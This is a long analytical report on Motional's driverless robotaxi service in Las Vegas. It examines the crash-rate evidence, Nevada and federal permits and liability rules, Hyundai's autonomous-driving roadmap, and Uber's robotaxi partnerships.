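A more practical objection is that ten cars, which drive too few miles to cause much harm, also provide little information about safety. Even if they drove 219,000 miles in their first year without an incident, the rule of three would still put the upper limit on their incident rate at almost 14 per million miles, several times the human crash rate. Motional wants hundreds of robotaxis in its two cities by the end of December. Unless it keeps most of them out of driverless service, it will multiply the public's exposure to risk long before the small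 fleet has driven enough to show that the service is safe.

The small launch is therefore easy to defend, but the expansion is much harder to defend on the evidence published so far. Motional could strengthen its case by stating in advance which results would make it pause, and by publishing its driverless miles and every crash. Uber already asks its partners for monthly figures on collisions, traffic citations and complaints, which means much of the data collection is under way.

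Injury crashes would give the earliest useful comparison. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, comes from other cities. If Las Vegas were similar, about 800,000 driverless miles without an injury crash would be enough to show that Motional's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Fifty cars could drive that far in nine months at the assumed pace, but even a fleet as safe as Waymo's would have a 41 per cent chance of at least one injury crash over that distance.

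## The Nevada and federal rules behind the service

Motional's Safety Review Board could decide the cars were ready to run without operators, but Motional and Uber also needed legal permission to sell rides. Hyundai certifies the car under federal rules. Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) regulates the driving system, and the Nevada Transportation Authority decides which companies may match driverless cars with paying passengers.

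| Approval | Who grants it | Who needs it here |
|---|---|---|
| Certification to the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards | The manufacturer, for its own car | Hyundai |
| Registration, and compliance with the state law on autonomous vehicles | DMV | Motional |
| Permit to match passengers with driverless cars | Nevada Transportation Authority | Uber |
| Business licences | The state, and the county or city | Companies that do business there |
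| Permission to serve the airport | Clark County Department of Aviation | Uber, if it adds airport trips |

### When a car may drive with nobody in it

*Chapter 482A* of the Nevada Revised Statutes (2026) sets the state's rules for the car itself. By default, a person must sit where they can take manual control immediately. A "fully autonomous vehicle", meaning one designed for Level 4 or 5 automation, may drive with nobody on board if it can reach a minimal risk condition when its driving system fails.

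The law defines that condition loosely. The car must reach "a reasonably safe state", which may include a complete stop, so a car that stops in a traffic lane could comply. The law doesn't specify how quickly or reliably the car must do this.

Chapter 482A uses the levels of driving automation in the 2016 edition of SAE J3016, unless the DMV adopts a later edition. The 2016 edition predates SAE's terms "remote assistance" and "remote driving", and the chapter has no rules of its own for people who assist a car remotely.

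The DMV can write regulations, but they may not add requirements for testing or operation beyond those in the chapter. The regulations may require certification that a car complies, which can come from the car's manufacturer, the developer of the driving system or a licensed certification facility. The law therefore allows Motional to certify its own system.

A company must have $5 million of insurance, or an equivalent deposit or bond, before it tests on public roads. It must also tell the DMV within ten business days about any crash during testing that injures someone or causes more than about $750 of damage. The DMV's 2020 approval for Motional to test without a safety driver did not cover a taxi business, which Nevada regulates through a separate law and agency.

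### Why Uber needs the permit

The Nevada Legislature created the robotaxi permit in 2017. According to the summary in the Nevada Legislature's *AB69* (2017), the rules are generally consistent with those for ride-hailing companies. The current version, *Chapter 706B* of the Nevada Revised Statutes (2026), requires a permit for any "autonomous vehicle network company", which is a company that connects passengers to fully autonomous vehicles for compensation.

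In the Las Vegas service, that company is Uber, because its app does the matching. The first four permits are consistent with this, since Uber has one through a subsidiary and Motional has none. The Nevada Transportation Authority's *Order and Permit* for Zoox is numbered AVNC 001, and the Authority assigned 002 to Tesla, 003 to Waymo and 004 to Aviari Services, which Uber wholly owns. InsideEVs reported after the August approvals that Uber would fill its allowance with cars from Motional and Zoox.

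Uber did not need this permit while Motional's operators were still in the cars. *Chapter 706A* of the Nevada Revised Statutes (2026), which governs ride-hailing, also lets a company such as Uber match passengers with a "monitored autonomous vehicle", in which an employee of the car's provider must stay whenever it operates. The service that opened in March fits that description.

When the operators left the cars on 2 December, the rides came under a different chapter of Nevada law, with different rules on permits and liability.

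Aviari applied on 10 July 2026, and the Authority approved it on 20 August. The draft order in the Nevada Transportation Authority's *Meeting Notice and Agenda* (2026) allows up to 1,000 cars in Clark County, within the operational design domain. Before receiving the permit, Aviari had to:

- provide a sworn statement and an inspection report for each vehicle;
- file its rates;
- show that it had the required insurance;
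- notify the Authority when its customer app was complete, so that staff could check it;
- pay any outstanding fees.

The draft gave Aviari 120 days to meet these conditions, which would be until 18 December if the period began on the day of the vote. Motional's driverless service opened 16 days before that deadline. The August papers do not say when staff issued the permit, but Uber could not lawfully have sold driverless rides under it before it was issued. In its announcement, the Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) instead describes the deadline as 120 days to begin operations after a permit is issued.

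Chapter 706B requires some features of an Uber ride. The company must provide the licence plate number before the passenger gets in, offer a fare estimate and send an itemised receipt. It may not accept cash or take a longer route than necessary, but the Authority must excuse a detour that the car makes because of its operational design domain. Without this exception, a car that avoids highways could break the rule on many trips.

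A company also needs the Authority's approval before changing the operational design domain, the mapped service area or the operating parameters. Motional's plan to add hours may therefore need approval, depending on whether the noon to 10 p.m. schedule is one of those parameters.

### The August decision on 7,000 cars

At the same meeting, the Authority's three commissioners unanimously approved all three pending applications:

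| Company | Date of application, 2026 | Cars requested | Cars approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 11 May | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Waymo | 8 June | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Aviari (Uber) | 10 July | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The total of 7,000 is a ceiling, and no company has promised to reach it. It covers each company's first 12 months after receiving its permit, so the three periods may not coincide. Zoox's allowance of 100 cars is separate. Motional had fewer than two dozen cars at the opening, about 2 per cent of Uber's share at most.

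The companies chose these numbers. The law does not specify how many robotaxis Clark County needs, and Section 706B.310 of the Nevada Administrative Code requires only that a permit note the limit on vehicles, "if any". Once an application is complete and the company meets the requirements, the Authority must issue a permit within 30 days. So the Authority approved the applications mainly because it had little legal basis for refusing them.

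Taxi companies tried to stop or slow the process. A group that includes Nevada Yellow Cab and runs more than 1,000 taxis asked to take part in the Waymo case on 16 July and the Aviari case on 13 August. Clark County has about 3,530 authorised taxis, and the new permits allow almost twice as many robotaxis. In its filings, included in the Authority's August papers, the group pointed out that the state caps the number of taxis and fixes their fares, partly because too many vehicles can worsen congestion and service. It argued that exempting robotaxis from both rules would be a "State-sponsored thumb on the competitive scales" and could put thousands of its employees out of work. No union joined these filings.

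Waymo answered that taxis and robotaxis serve different markets, because passengers book robotaxis in advance through an app. It also pointed to rules that protect taxis, such as one that generally bars a robotaxi waiting for a ride from parking within 50 feet of a taxi stand. The claim about separate markets is weak, since someone leaving a casino may choose between a taxi at the door and a car in the app. The group replied that a robotaxi's passenger "is still a passenger who is no longer transported by a licensed taxicab".

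Vaughn Hartung, the Authority's chairman, rejected the group's requests on 28 July and 14 August. The cap on taxis and the duty to "foster sound economic conditions" both come from chapter 706, the taxi and bus law, which chapter 706B forbids the Authority to apply to robotaxi companies. Hartung concluded that the Legislature had chosen this unequal treatment, and he did not decide whether the robotaxis would harm the taxi trade.

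This is a sound reading of the statute. But when the Authority announced the approvals, it described its mission as "fair and impartial regulation" that fosters sound economic conditions, which is almost exactly what the taxi companies had asked it for. Their complaint is really with the Legislature. They could also run driverless taxis themselves, since section 706.88398 of the Nevada Revised Statutes requires the Taxicab Authority to let them if they hold the robotaxi permits. Those cars would still have to follow the taxi rules, so the companies would remain at a disadvantage.

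The taxi group had a stronger complaint about access to documents. It filed its objection to Aviari on the last permitted day without having seen even a redacted copy of the application. Hartung rejected the objection the next day, the same day by which the Authority had promised to answer the group's records request. According to the order, the right to see public records is separate from the permit case and does not delay it.

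In a related dispute, the Livery Operators' Association, which represents limousine companies, objected to Tesla's request to keep parts of its application secret forever, including its prices and staff training. A commissioner reviewed the full document in private and upheld every redaction. The association appealed on 10 August, asking the Authority to settle the matter before voting on the permit. It pointed out that Lyft's entire 2015 application had been public.

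### Who judges how well the cars drive

The taxi group also raised safety, citing Waymo's recall of nearly 3,900 cars after some entered closed highway work zones, and Waymo vehicles that got stuck in crowds in San Francisco on 4 July. Hartung answered that an applicant's past safety performance is not a criterion for a permit under chapter 706B. The DMV regulates the technology, and the Authority's powers to suspend or revoke a permit apply after it is issued.

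Those later powers are narrower than this answer suggests. Under chapter 706B, the Authority can suspend a permit or fine a company up to $100,000 only for a wilful violation that endangers public safety in a way unrelated to chapter 482A. It might be able to penalize a company that deliberately left passengers somewhere dangerous. It probably could not penalize one whose robotaxi ran red lights because of faulty software, since the company did not intend the violation and chapter 482A covers the driving system.

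That case would go to the DMV, which can fine a company up to $2,500 for a violation of chapter 482A. Ten cars earning the assumed $3,000 a day would cover this fine in less than a day. Nevada also bars a robotaxi company from matching passengers with a vehicle that doesn't comply with the chapter. But the chapter mainly requires the car to be capable of a safe stop, and a car can meet that requirement and still drive badly.

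Nevada requires a permit holder to report its crashes twice, seven and thirteen months after it receives its permit. Each report must include the number of crashes and the highest, lowest and average payments for injuries and property damage. The reports are confidential, and the Legislature gets only combined figures. The law does not require mileage, so a crash rate could not be calculated even from the full reports alone.

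These reports focus on payments because their legal purpose is to check whether the required insurance is sufficient. They cover only the time from accepting a ride request to dropping off the last passenger, so they include a crash on the way to a pick-up but not one involving an empty car waiting for its next request.

The Authority required much faster reporting when it gave Tesla a temporary permit for ten cars on 27 July. Tesla had five working days to report any accident, security incident, data interruption or robotaxi that became disabled on the road. The Authority would therefore also learn about cars that block traffic without hitting anything. The draft orders for Waymo and Aviari contain no similar condition.

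### What the county, the cities and the airport control

Most of the Strip is outside the City of Las Vegas, in an area that Clark County governs directly, while downtown is inside the city. Neither government can decide how many robotaxis operate on its streets.

Chapter 706B bars local governments from requiring a robotaxi company to get a local operating permit or pay special taxes or fees. They can still require an ordinary business licence and enforce rules that apply to every driver. For example, the county could close a street to all traffic during a parade, but not to robotaxis alone.

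County officials are unhappy with this arrangement. In *Tesla asked Las Vegas for 5,000 robotaxi permits* (Gioino, 2026), a spokesperson says the county does not authorise robotaxis but is "directly impacted" by them, naming its fire department, its business licensing office and the airport. If a robotaxi blocks a fire engine, for example, county firefighters have to deal with it. The commissioners partly addressed this by requiring each of the three companies to give first responders a 24-hour emergency contact, which helps when a car is stuck but gives the county no say in where the cars go.

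Chapter 706B makes an exception for the airport, which may require its own permit, charge fees and set any other condition for operating there. The Authority included Harry Reid International Airport in the approved area, but companies must first get permission from the Clark County Department of Aviation. Uber therefore needs more than its state permit to add airport trips.

Chapter 482A also forbids local governments to impose fees or requirements on autonomous vehicles, with no exception for airports, so it may conflict with the airport's powers. A company could use the ban to challenge an airport fee. The Authority set its August conditions on the assumption that the airport's powers still apply, and a company that wants good pick-up points at the terminals has a reason not to fight the airport in court.

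### A federal certificate for the car, not the driver

The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) cover a vehicle's design and equipment, such as brakes, lights, mirrors and crash protection. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes these standards but does not approve each model before it goes on sale. Instead, the manufacturer certifies that its vehicle complies and attaches a certification label. Nevada will not register an autonomous vehicle without this label.

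The standards could establish that the Ioniq 5's brakes stop the car within a required distance, but not that its software can judge a gap in traffic or choose a sensible place to stop. States test human drivers on those skills separately before issuing a licence, but there is no equivalent federal test for a driving system. Motional's car is certified to the FMVSS, as the company claims, but that is very little evidence of how well it drives.

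Hyundai could certify the robotaxi in the usual way because the vehicle kept the steering wheel, pedals and other controls of an ordinary car. Zoox needed an exemption from NHTSA because its vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, and several standards are written for vehicles that have them. Gioino reports that the exemption is valid for two years and covers up to 2,500 vehicles nationwide. The Authority had already amended Zoox's state permit in July to allow fares, and Zoox began charging them on 10 August, after it received the exemption.

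Hyundai's choice to keep the driver's seat is less elegant but legally simpler. The seat takes up space and no passenger may use it, but the cars do not depend on an exemption that expires. If Motional could afford 5,000 of them, the federal limit on Zoox's vehicles would not apply, but Uber's Nevada permit still would.

Federal regulators mostly act after a car is on the road. An order that NHTSA first issued in 2021 requires the crash reporting that produced the files Jang studied. NHTSA can investigate a suspected defect and press for a recall. In July 2026 its administrator wrote to robotaxi developers about cars that interfered with emergency crews, according to the taxi group's filing.

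A recall can correct faulty software across a whole fleet, an advantage over retraining human drivers one at a time. But someone has to notice the fault first, usually because cars have already done something wrong. Until then, the public relies mainly on the company's own safety case.

### Is Nevada permissive?

In California, a company must go through more stages before it can sell driverless rides. The state's DMV issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and putting cars into general use. To carry passengers, a company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, whose pilot programmes do not allow fares.

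On paper, Nevada is the more permissive state because its statutes do not require this progression. A company whose car meets chapter 482A can apply directly for a permit to charge passengers. Neither chapter requires a minimum number of test miles or a period of free rides, and the DMV cannot add its own requirements.

The Authority has sometimes used permit conditions to make companies roll out their services in stages. According to Gioino, Zoox started with free rides and a limit of 65 vehicles. In July 2026, the Authority raised the limit to 100 and allowed Zoox to charge fares. Gioino suggests that the Authority used Zoox as a template when it limited Tesla to ten cars at first.

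The rest of Tesla's case does not support this. The Authority issued the ten-car permit on 27 July and approved 5,000 cars 24 days later. The day before that vote, Gioino reported that Tesla had not said when rides would begin. A trial stage is useful only if the regulator sees how the cars perform before allowing more, and the Authority had little or no time to do that before it raised the limit.

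Tesla's temporary permit also required "appropriate human supervision" under SAE standards. Gioino took this to mean that Nevada was stricter than Texas, where Tesla already gave some rides with no monitor in the car. But under SAE's J3016 standard, a Level 4 car needs no human supervisor, so the permit may not require any supervision for such a car.

Motional moved more gradually than Nevada law required, running months of supervised rides and opening with a small fleet. It could legally move faster from now on, as could another company with the same permit.

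### Who pays, and who gets the ticket

Suppose that a Motional car on its way to a pick-up turns across a cycle lane and injures a cyclist. While the cars carried operators, they fell under the chapter 706A rule that the provider of a monitored autonomous vehicle is liable for damages as if it were a human driver. The provider is the company that owns and operates the car, which would probably have been Motional. The cyclist could sue the provider without proving which part of the software failed, but would still have to show that the car drove carelessly.

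That rule does not apply to driverless cars under an Authority permit, and chapter 706B has no replacement for it. The cyclist's lawyer would have to rely on general negligence and product liability law. Motional would be the obvious defendant if the planner chose a dangerous path, and Hyundai might be if the steering motor broke. Uber could also face a claim, perhaps for keeping the cars in service after learning of similar incidents.

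Since 2025, Nevada has protected ride-hailing companies from automatic liability for what their drivers do. But chapter 706A defines a driver as a natural person, so the protection does not clearly extend to driverless rides. This doesn't make Uber liable for every crash, but it may have to defend itself without the protection it has when the driver is human.

Chapter 482A also protects a carmaker if a third party converts its vehicle into an autonomous one and the conversion causes the injury. This could cover Hyundai if an outside company bought ordinary Ioniq 5s and added sensors to them. But Hyundai installs the sensors on its own production line and owns most of Motional, so it might have trouble convincing a court that a third party had converted the car.

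The permit holder must have at least $1.5 million of insurance for each crash that happens during a ride or on the way to one, regardless of who is at fault. That is less than a third of the $5 million that Nevada requires for testing, even though a car in service carries members of the public. The $1.5 million would cover most injuries to one cyclist, but perhaps not a crash that permanently disabled several people, though they could still sue for the rest.

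Robotaxis must obey traffic laws, and Nevada's chapter 482A treats the driving system as performing the physical acts that those laws require of a human driver. This makes it legal for the driver's seat to be empty, but the chapter doesn't name any person as the driver or specify who receives the ticket if one of Motional's cars runs a red light. A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets police send a notice of the violation to the company responsible for the car, but Nevada's chapter has no such procedure.

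## Why Hyundai's driverless taxis come before its Level 2++ cars

Hyundai Motor Group already has cars in Las Vegas that carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, but it does not expect to sell a Level 2++ car until the second half of 2028. Such a car would drive its owner across a city while the owner watches the road, so on paper it automates less than the robotaxi does.

The Korea Daily's *Hyundai autonomous driving* (2026), published two days after the launch, cites experts who say Level 4 is not necessarily harder technology than Level 2++, because the levels differ in who drives and who is liable. SAE views its level numbers the same way. This explains how a robotaxi could come first, but not why Hyundai is late with a kind of car that Tesla already sells.

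### The roadmap of September 2026

The group announced its dates on 11 September 2026 at an Autonomous Driving Media Day (김, 2026, *2028년 엔비디아, 2029년 자체 '아트리아 AI'…현대차그룹, 자율주행 '투트랙' 양산 속도전*). It was held at the headquarters of 42dot, the group's driving-software subsidiary, in Seongnam, near Seoul. Hyundai plans to buy technology from the American chipmaker Nvidia first and introduce its own system, Atria AI, a year later. 42dot is developing Atria with the Advanced Vehicle Platform (AVP) Division, which Hyundai shares with its affiliate Kia.

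| Planned date | What Hyundai plans | Software or partner |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Level 4 pilot in Gwangju, South Korea | Korea's transport ministry |
| First half of 2028 | Level 2+ cars, hands-free on highways | Nvidia |
| Second half of 2028 | Level 2++ cars, hands-free in cities too | Nvidia |
| Second half of 2029 | Level 2++ cars | Atria AI |
| No date | Level 3 cars | Not announced |

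Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor Group targets hands-free urban driving by 2029*, gives the 2028 and 2029 entries as production dates but does not name the country where the cars will first go on sale. The Level 3 entry has become somewhat less urgent. In January, Park Min-woo, the new head of both the AVP Division and 42dot, had named Level 3 alongside Level 2++ as a goal for all models from entry-level to flagship, according to The Korean Car Blog's *Hyundai Targets Tesla With Commercialization-First Autonomous Driving Strategy Under Park Min-woo*.

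Atria needs a great deal of driving data because it is an end-to-end system, and Hyundai plans to collect it through what it calls a "data flywheel". Cars record what happens on the road, engineers use the recordings to train and test the software, and the cars receive the improved software and record more data.

So far, the group has only about 40 cars dedicated to collecting data. If each drove 200 miles a day on 300 days a year, together they would cover 2.4 million miles a year. At that rate, they would need almost 3,000 years to match the 7 billion miles that Lee estimates for Tesla at the end of 2025.

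Customers' cars could close the gap much faster. Hyundai and Kia sell more than 7 million vehicles a year in about 190 countries. If a tenth of the cars sold in one year each drove 10,000 miles a year, together they would cover 7 billion miles annually. But those cars must have suitable sensors and send their recordings back. Collection of recordings from customers' cars will begin in Korea with one model, the Grandeur saloon, according to WardsAuto (2026).

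Hyundai expects to have accumulated more data than its competitors by 2033. If that means passing Tesla's present total, it will be easy once Hyundai's 2028 cars sell well. Passing Tesla's 2033 total would be much harder, because Tesla's customers will keep adding data as they drive.

Total mileage may also be the wrong measure. Kyungmin Lee, who heads Hyundai's driving-software development, argues that the most instructive 1 per cent of the data decides how well a system drives. 황 (2026), in *"1%로 승부"···현대차, '데이터 플라이휠' 전략 고도화*, reports that Hyundai looks for this data in events such as sudden braking and sharp steering. Teams in Korea and the United States share the work around the clock, which Lee calls "Follow the Sun", according to Financial News. This is a sensible way to use a small dataset, but a company with 7 billion miles of data can also select its most instructive 1 per cent.

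### A few districts and a lot of sensors

Motional's cars serve a few mapped districts of one city, while the owner of a Level 2++ car can drive it on any road in the country. Experts cited by The Korea Daily think the limited area can make a robotaxi easier to develop in some respects, because engineers can train it intensively on local roads and traffic. A Level 2++ car typically relies only on a navigation map and its cameras.

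A company evidently does not need as much driving data as Tesla has to run a driverless car in a small area, though it does need good maps and a car that can cope with its own failures. By the middle of 2025, Waymo was already carrying passengers in driverless cars and had about 160 million kilometres (100 million miles) of driving data, about a seventieth of Tesla's estimated total half a year later. Motional removed its operators after far fewer miles than Waymo had driven.

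The breadth of the road network is a weaker explanation for Hyundai's delay. A company can sell a Level 2++ car that handles some junctions badly, because the owner is supposed to catch its mistakes. Tesla has done so for years, and the Chinese carmakers BYD and XPeng also sell driver-assistance systems.

The two products differ more in the price of their hardware. High-performance lidar still costs millions of won, or upwards of a thousand dollars, and Motional's robotaxi has five lidars among its 29 sensors. Hyundai's Nvidia-based cars will start with cameras, ultrasonic sensors and a radar, but no lidar, according to Jin's *Hyundai Motor to roll out in-house driver-assist system in 2029* (2026). An Ioniq 6 that the group used to test Atria had eight cameras and one radar, according to Tarantas News' *Hyundai's Euisun Chung tests an end-to-end self-driving Ioniq 6 at 42dot*.

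A robotaxi company can spread the cost of a car over its trips, while a private buyer would have to cover all of it. No price for Motional's car is public, but *Hyundai's answer to the EV slowdown is building tens of thousands of robotaxis* (Popa, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of about $125,000 for Waymo's purpose-built Ojai. If a car at that price made the 20 trips a day assumed earlier for Las Vegas, 350 days a year for five years, it would make 35,000 trips and cost about $3.60 per trip.

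Hyundai has little room to raise its prices. In November its vice-chairman put the cost gap with Chinese carmakers at about 30 per cent and said the group hoped to narrow it over three years, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng.

Hyundai cannot simply install Motional's driving system in a family car, because the car has to use fewer and cheaper sensors, and the software depends on the sensors. Jeon Byung-wook, who heads autonomous driving research at the Korea Automotive Technology Institute, told The Korea Daily that developers build a Level 4 model to match its many sensors. "The two AI models are fundamentally not shareable," Jeon said. A planner trained to rely on lidar for distances would need at least retraining before it could use cameras instead.

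Jeon's word "fundamentally" may be too strong. Tesla is developing its supervised system and its Cybercab robotaxi with the same hardware and AI. Hyundai wants something similar and is standardising the sensors of Hyundai, Kia, 42dot and Motional around Nvidia's Hyperion 10 design. Hyundai Motor Group says it aims for a single architecture that scales from Level 2 to Level 4, with Motional providing the robotaxis. Jeon's remark fairly describes Hyundai's current cars, and it explains why six years of work at Motional have not also produced a Level 2++ car.

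### Owners, liability and Korean rules

Private cars could not have the inspections and control-room staff that support Motional's fleet. In January, Motional had about one person watching every three test cars. At that ratio, 100,000 private cars on the road at once would need more than 30,000 people to watch them.

This is a good reason not to expect Hyundai to sell a Level 4 car to the public soon. But a Level 2++ car doesn't need a control room, because its owner supervises it from the driver's seat. Hyundai has to design for owners who supervise poorly or never clean the camera lenses. Even so, Level 2++ should be cheaper to launch because it needs fewer staff.

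Liability would also probably lead a cautious carmaker with both systems ready to sell the supervised one first. When a supervised car crashes, the driver is usually responsible, whereas the manufacturer or operator has to answer for a Level 4 car.

Korean rules may explain some of the delay. In *Hyundai's 2-track self-driving bid risks losing control of software future*, Lee (2026) writes that Korea is about two years behind China in this technology because of strict regulation and a shortage of real driving data. Lee also reports that Hyundai failed a driving evaluation by the Korea Automobile Testing & Research Institute, a state body, on 2 December and had to postpone its field demonstrations. The test took place in the newly merged city of Jeonnam-Gwangju, so the failure probably affects the Level 4 pilot that Hyundai had promised there by the end of the year.

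Motional opened its driverless service in Las Vegas on the same date, and Nevada gave its cars no comparable driving test. This difference helps explain why the group's first driverless taxis are in Nevada rather than Korea. It doesn't show that Motional's cars would have failed in Gwangju, because a different team developed the system in Korea and Lee doesn't say what went wrong.

Korean rules explain much less about Level 2++. Tesla's supervised system is already available in Korea, though only in a limited form, and the Model Y was the country's best-selling passenger vehicle in August, with 9,638 new registrations, as Lee (2026) reported in *Hyundai plays catch-up as Tesla strengthens grip on Korea's EV market*. Hyundai could also have started in the United States, where those rules do not apply.

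### Separate teams and an unfinished car

The group assigned driver assistance and the design of the car's electronics to the AVP Division and 42dot, and Level 4 to Motional, according to *Hyundai Motor Company pushes ahead on autonomous driving* (Kim, 2026). At a press conference in Las Vegas in January, executives were still "looking at ways" for Motional and 42dot to share data and combine models. Tarantas News names Motional as a co-developer of Atria, but the January remarks and the September roadmap suggest any such role was small.

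This division of work let Motional develop its Las Vegas robotaxis without depending on progress in Seongnam. It also meant that Motional's progress did little to improve Hyundai's own cars.

The Korean side also had troubles. Song Chang-hyeon, who ran the AVP Division and favoured in-house software, left abruptly in December 2025, and his post was still vacant when the executives spoke in Las Vegas. Park, a former Nvidia executive, took over later in January and brought Hyundai much closer to Nvidia.

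The car is another obstacle. Nvidia's software already exists, but Hyundai will not put it on sale until 2028. Hyundai (2026) told investors in August that Level 2+ would arrive on its first mass-produced "software-defined vehicle", a car whose functions run mainly on central computers and which the maker can update remotely. Hyundai therefore needs a new electronic design as well as driving software. Motional did not have to wait for that design because it could add its own computers and control links to an Ioniq 5, though only a commercial fleet would accept the cost.

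On this evidence, the robotaxi could come first because its service area is small and there is money for its sensors, while the personal car is still two years away mostly because Hyundai was late to develop it. Tesla and the Chinese carmakers face the same wide road network and price-conscious buyers, yet they already sell driver assistance.

### Chung's two years

Executive Chair Chung Euisun gave much the same diagnosis on 3 December, the day after the launch, at the opening of an electric-car plant in Ulsan. Nam quotes him telling reporters that "it is true that we are lagging behind" Tesla and Chinese cars. He said cooperation between hardware and software developers had been slow, and that Hyundai, as a traditional carmaker, had needed time to reconcile their ways of thinking. In Lee's fuller quotation, Chung places these "bottlenecks" inside the group's research and development centre,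 so he was describing friction in Korea, not with Motional.

Chung expects Hyundai's record in vehicle safety to help it catch up in about two years. Chung thinks that by then, organizations such as NHTSA and the research firm J.D. Power will be rating cars on how well and how safely they drive themselves.

According to Nam, Hyundai will draw level with the leaders in two years, but Ifeng says it will take about two years to reach competitors' current standard. Hyundai would then still be behind by whatever progress they make in the meantime. An industry official quoted by Lee made the same objection to the whole plan, calling the use of Nvidia pragmatic but warning that rivals could make a bigger leap while Hyundai waits.

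Hyundai's Level 2++ cars, which will use Nvidia's software, should be new on the market in December 2028, two years after the speech. Atria is due up to a year later, so even if Chung is right about the date, Hyundai will have caught up using a system that other carmakers can also buy.

The group's earlier targets are a reason for caution:

- In March 2025, Song promised Level 2+ features by the end of 2027, according to LatestLY.
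- In July 2025, Kyungmin Lee said a Level 2+ car with Atria would come in the fourth quarter of 2027, as The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai to Mass-Produce Vehicle Integrating Autonomous Driving and SDV Technologies by 2028* reported.
- In January 2026, Yoo Ji-han, who ran the group's autonomous driving development centre, was still speaking of Atria in production cars that year or the next.

By September 2026, Hyundai had delayed its first Atria car to late 2029. Level 2+ slipped by only a few months, to the first half of 2028, because Nvidia will supply it. The delay is almost entirely in Hyundai's own software. This comparison slightly overstates Atria's delay, since the 2029 car is meant to handle city streets and the car planned for 2027 was not.

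Park calls the new date "a strategic choice" and says Hyundai could move faster but does not want to rush an immature system. This is a reasonable explanation, but it would be more convincing if Hyundai had not previously set an earlier target and if the state test in Gwangju had gone better.

### Georgia-built cars for Waymo

Hyundai can also profit from robotaxis without relying on its own driving software. In August 2024 it announced a "foundry" business that would sell Level 4-ready cars to software companies, much as chip foundries make chips to other companies' designs. The plan drew on Hyundai's work with Motional, according to S&P Global's *Hyundai to sell autonomous vehicles to software companies*. Waymo, Motional's largest competitor, became the first big customer in October 2024.

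Hyundai builds Ioniq 5s with duplicate hardware and powered doors for Waymo at its plant near Savannah, Georgia. Waymo then fits them with its sixth-generation driving system in Arizona. On 1 October 2026, the first day of the fourth quarter, Hyundai Motor's chief executive, José Muñoz, told iNews24 that deliveries had begun "this quarter". Hyundai had earlier promised the first commercial deliveries for that quarter, after a round of test cars.

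In September, Muñoz said for the first time that the order was for "tens of thousands" of cars. Waymo has about 4,000 vehicles in 14 American cities, so even 20,000 Ioniq 5s would be five times its current fleet. Motional's target for the end of the year is only in the hundreds.

Neither Popa nor 金融界's *现代汽车为Waymo造车* (2026) gives a date by which Hyundai will have built them all, and 金融界 notes that the opportunity depends on Waymo and others expanding as planned. Waymo also has the Ojai, whose bodies come from the Chinese carmaker Zeekr. Popa calls the Ojai the cheaper car, but the Ioniq 5 avoids the tariff on Chinese-built bodies.

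The fleet order matters to Hyundai because Americans are buying fewer electric cars than it expected when it planned the plant. The federal tax credit for buyers has ended, and Hyundai has adapted the plant to make more hybrids. A large order is steadier than sales to individuals and keeps the electric-car production line busy. Muñoz also hopes to export robotaxis, although the European Union's only EU-wide approval route allows just 1,500 fully automated cars of each type a year.

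Muñoz says robotaxi manufacturing is already profitable and is becoming its own business unit. Hyundai has not published figures to support this, and he said it before commercial deliveries to Waymo began, so the profit is very unlikely to have come from those tens of thousands of cars. The claim is still believable, because a carmaker gets paid when it delivers a finished vehicle, whether or not the robotaxi ever earns back its cost in fares.

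Hyundai's contract to sell cars to Waymo is a hedge against Motional's failure. Hyundai gets car sales if Waymo dominates the market, and if Motional succeeds, Hyundai owns most of a company that can earn money on every ride for years. The contract does not protect Hyundai from a general slump in robotaxis, which would hurt both businesses.

The contract suits Motional less well, because its parent, Hyundai, is helping its strongest rival to grow. Waymo also carries passengers in Las Vegas, so Ioniq 5s with competing driving systems could one day operate in the same city. The contract also gives Hyundai a benchmark for its spending on Motional. If Hyundai made $10,000 on each car it sold to Waymo, it would have to sell 44,000 cars to recover the $440 million it put into Motional in May 2025 alone. A finance director might well ask why the group needs its own driving system when other developers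 will buy its cars.

### What Las Vegas is worth to Hyundai

The best explanation is that Hyundai wants control of its driving technology. A carmaker without its own driving system may end up just supplying vehicles to companies that have one, and those companies would keep the fares and the data. Hyundai already depends on Nvidia for its first Level 2++ cars. Park said in September that the partnership did not mean "leaving our destiny entirely in their hands". The launch gives that claim some support, because Hyundai now controls a company whose software drives paying passengers without a human supervisor.

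Motional's experience could also help the rest of the group. Hyundai said in January that it was reviewing how to combine Motional's safety validation and experience running a service with 42dot's work on personal cars. These may prove more useful than the driving model, because a method for deciding whether new software is safe to release can carry over to a car with different sensors, even if the software cannot. Muñoz expects the experience in Las Vegas to matter in the robotaxi business, and it should help Hyundai show other customers that an Ioniq 5 can work without a driver.

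The recordings are worth less for now because the ten cars assumed earlier would add only about 220,000 miles a year, and they record with lidars that Hyundai's first Level 2++ cars will lack. Under the group's plan for common sensors, data from Motional, Hyundai, Kia and 42dot would follow the same standard, and each company could use the others' data, according to 新浪汽车's *基于艾尼氪5打造，现代2026Q4交付首批Waymo自动驾驶出租车* (2026). Motional would presumably then have to move its robotaxi to the new sensors and repeat much of its testing.

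Hyundai's commitments and risks go beyond its subsidies to Motional. It is supporting Motional's system and Atria while adapting Nvidia's, and all three need scarce engineers. It also plans a 100-megawatt data centre with more than 50,000 AI processors, to open from 2029. A serious crash in Las Vegas would involve a car with a Hyundai badge, whoever wrote the software, and could damage the reputation for safety that Chung is relying on.

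The cost will grow if the service does well. Motional plans to enter more cities in 2027, when Hyundai will still have no Level 2++ car to sell.

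## Uber's deals with many robotaxi suppliers

Hyundai pays for most of Motional's work, but Motional gets its passengers from Uber. Uber depends much less on Motional, because it sends some of its ordinary ride requests to other companies' robotaxis instead of building its own driving system. Modern Robotics' *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas* (2026) calls Las Vegas the first American city where Uber riders can get cars from two fully driverless partners, Motional and Zoox.

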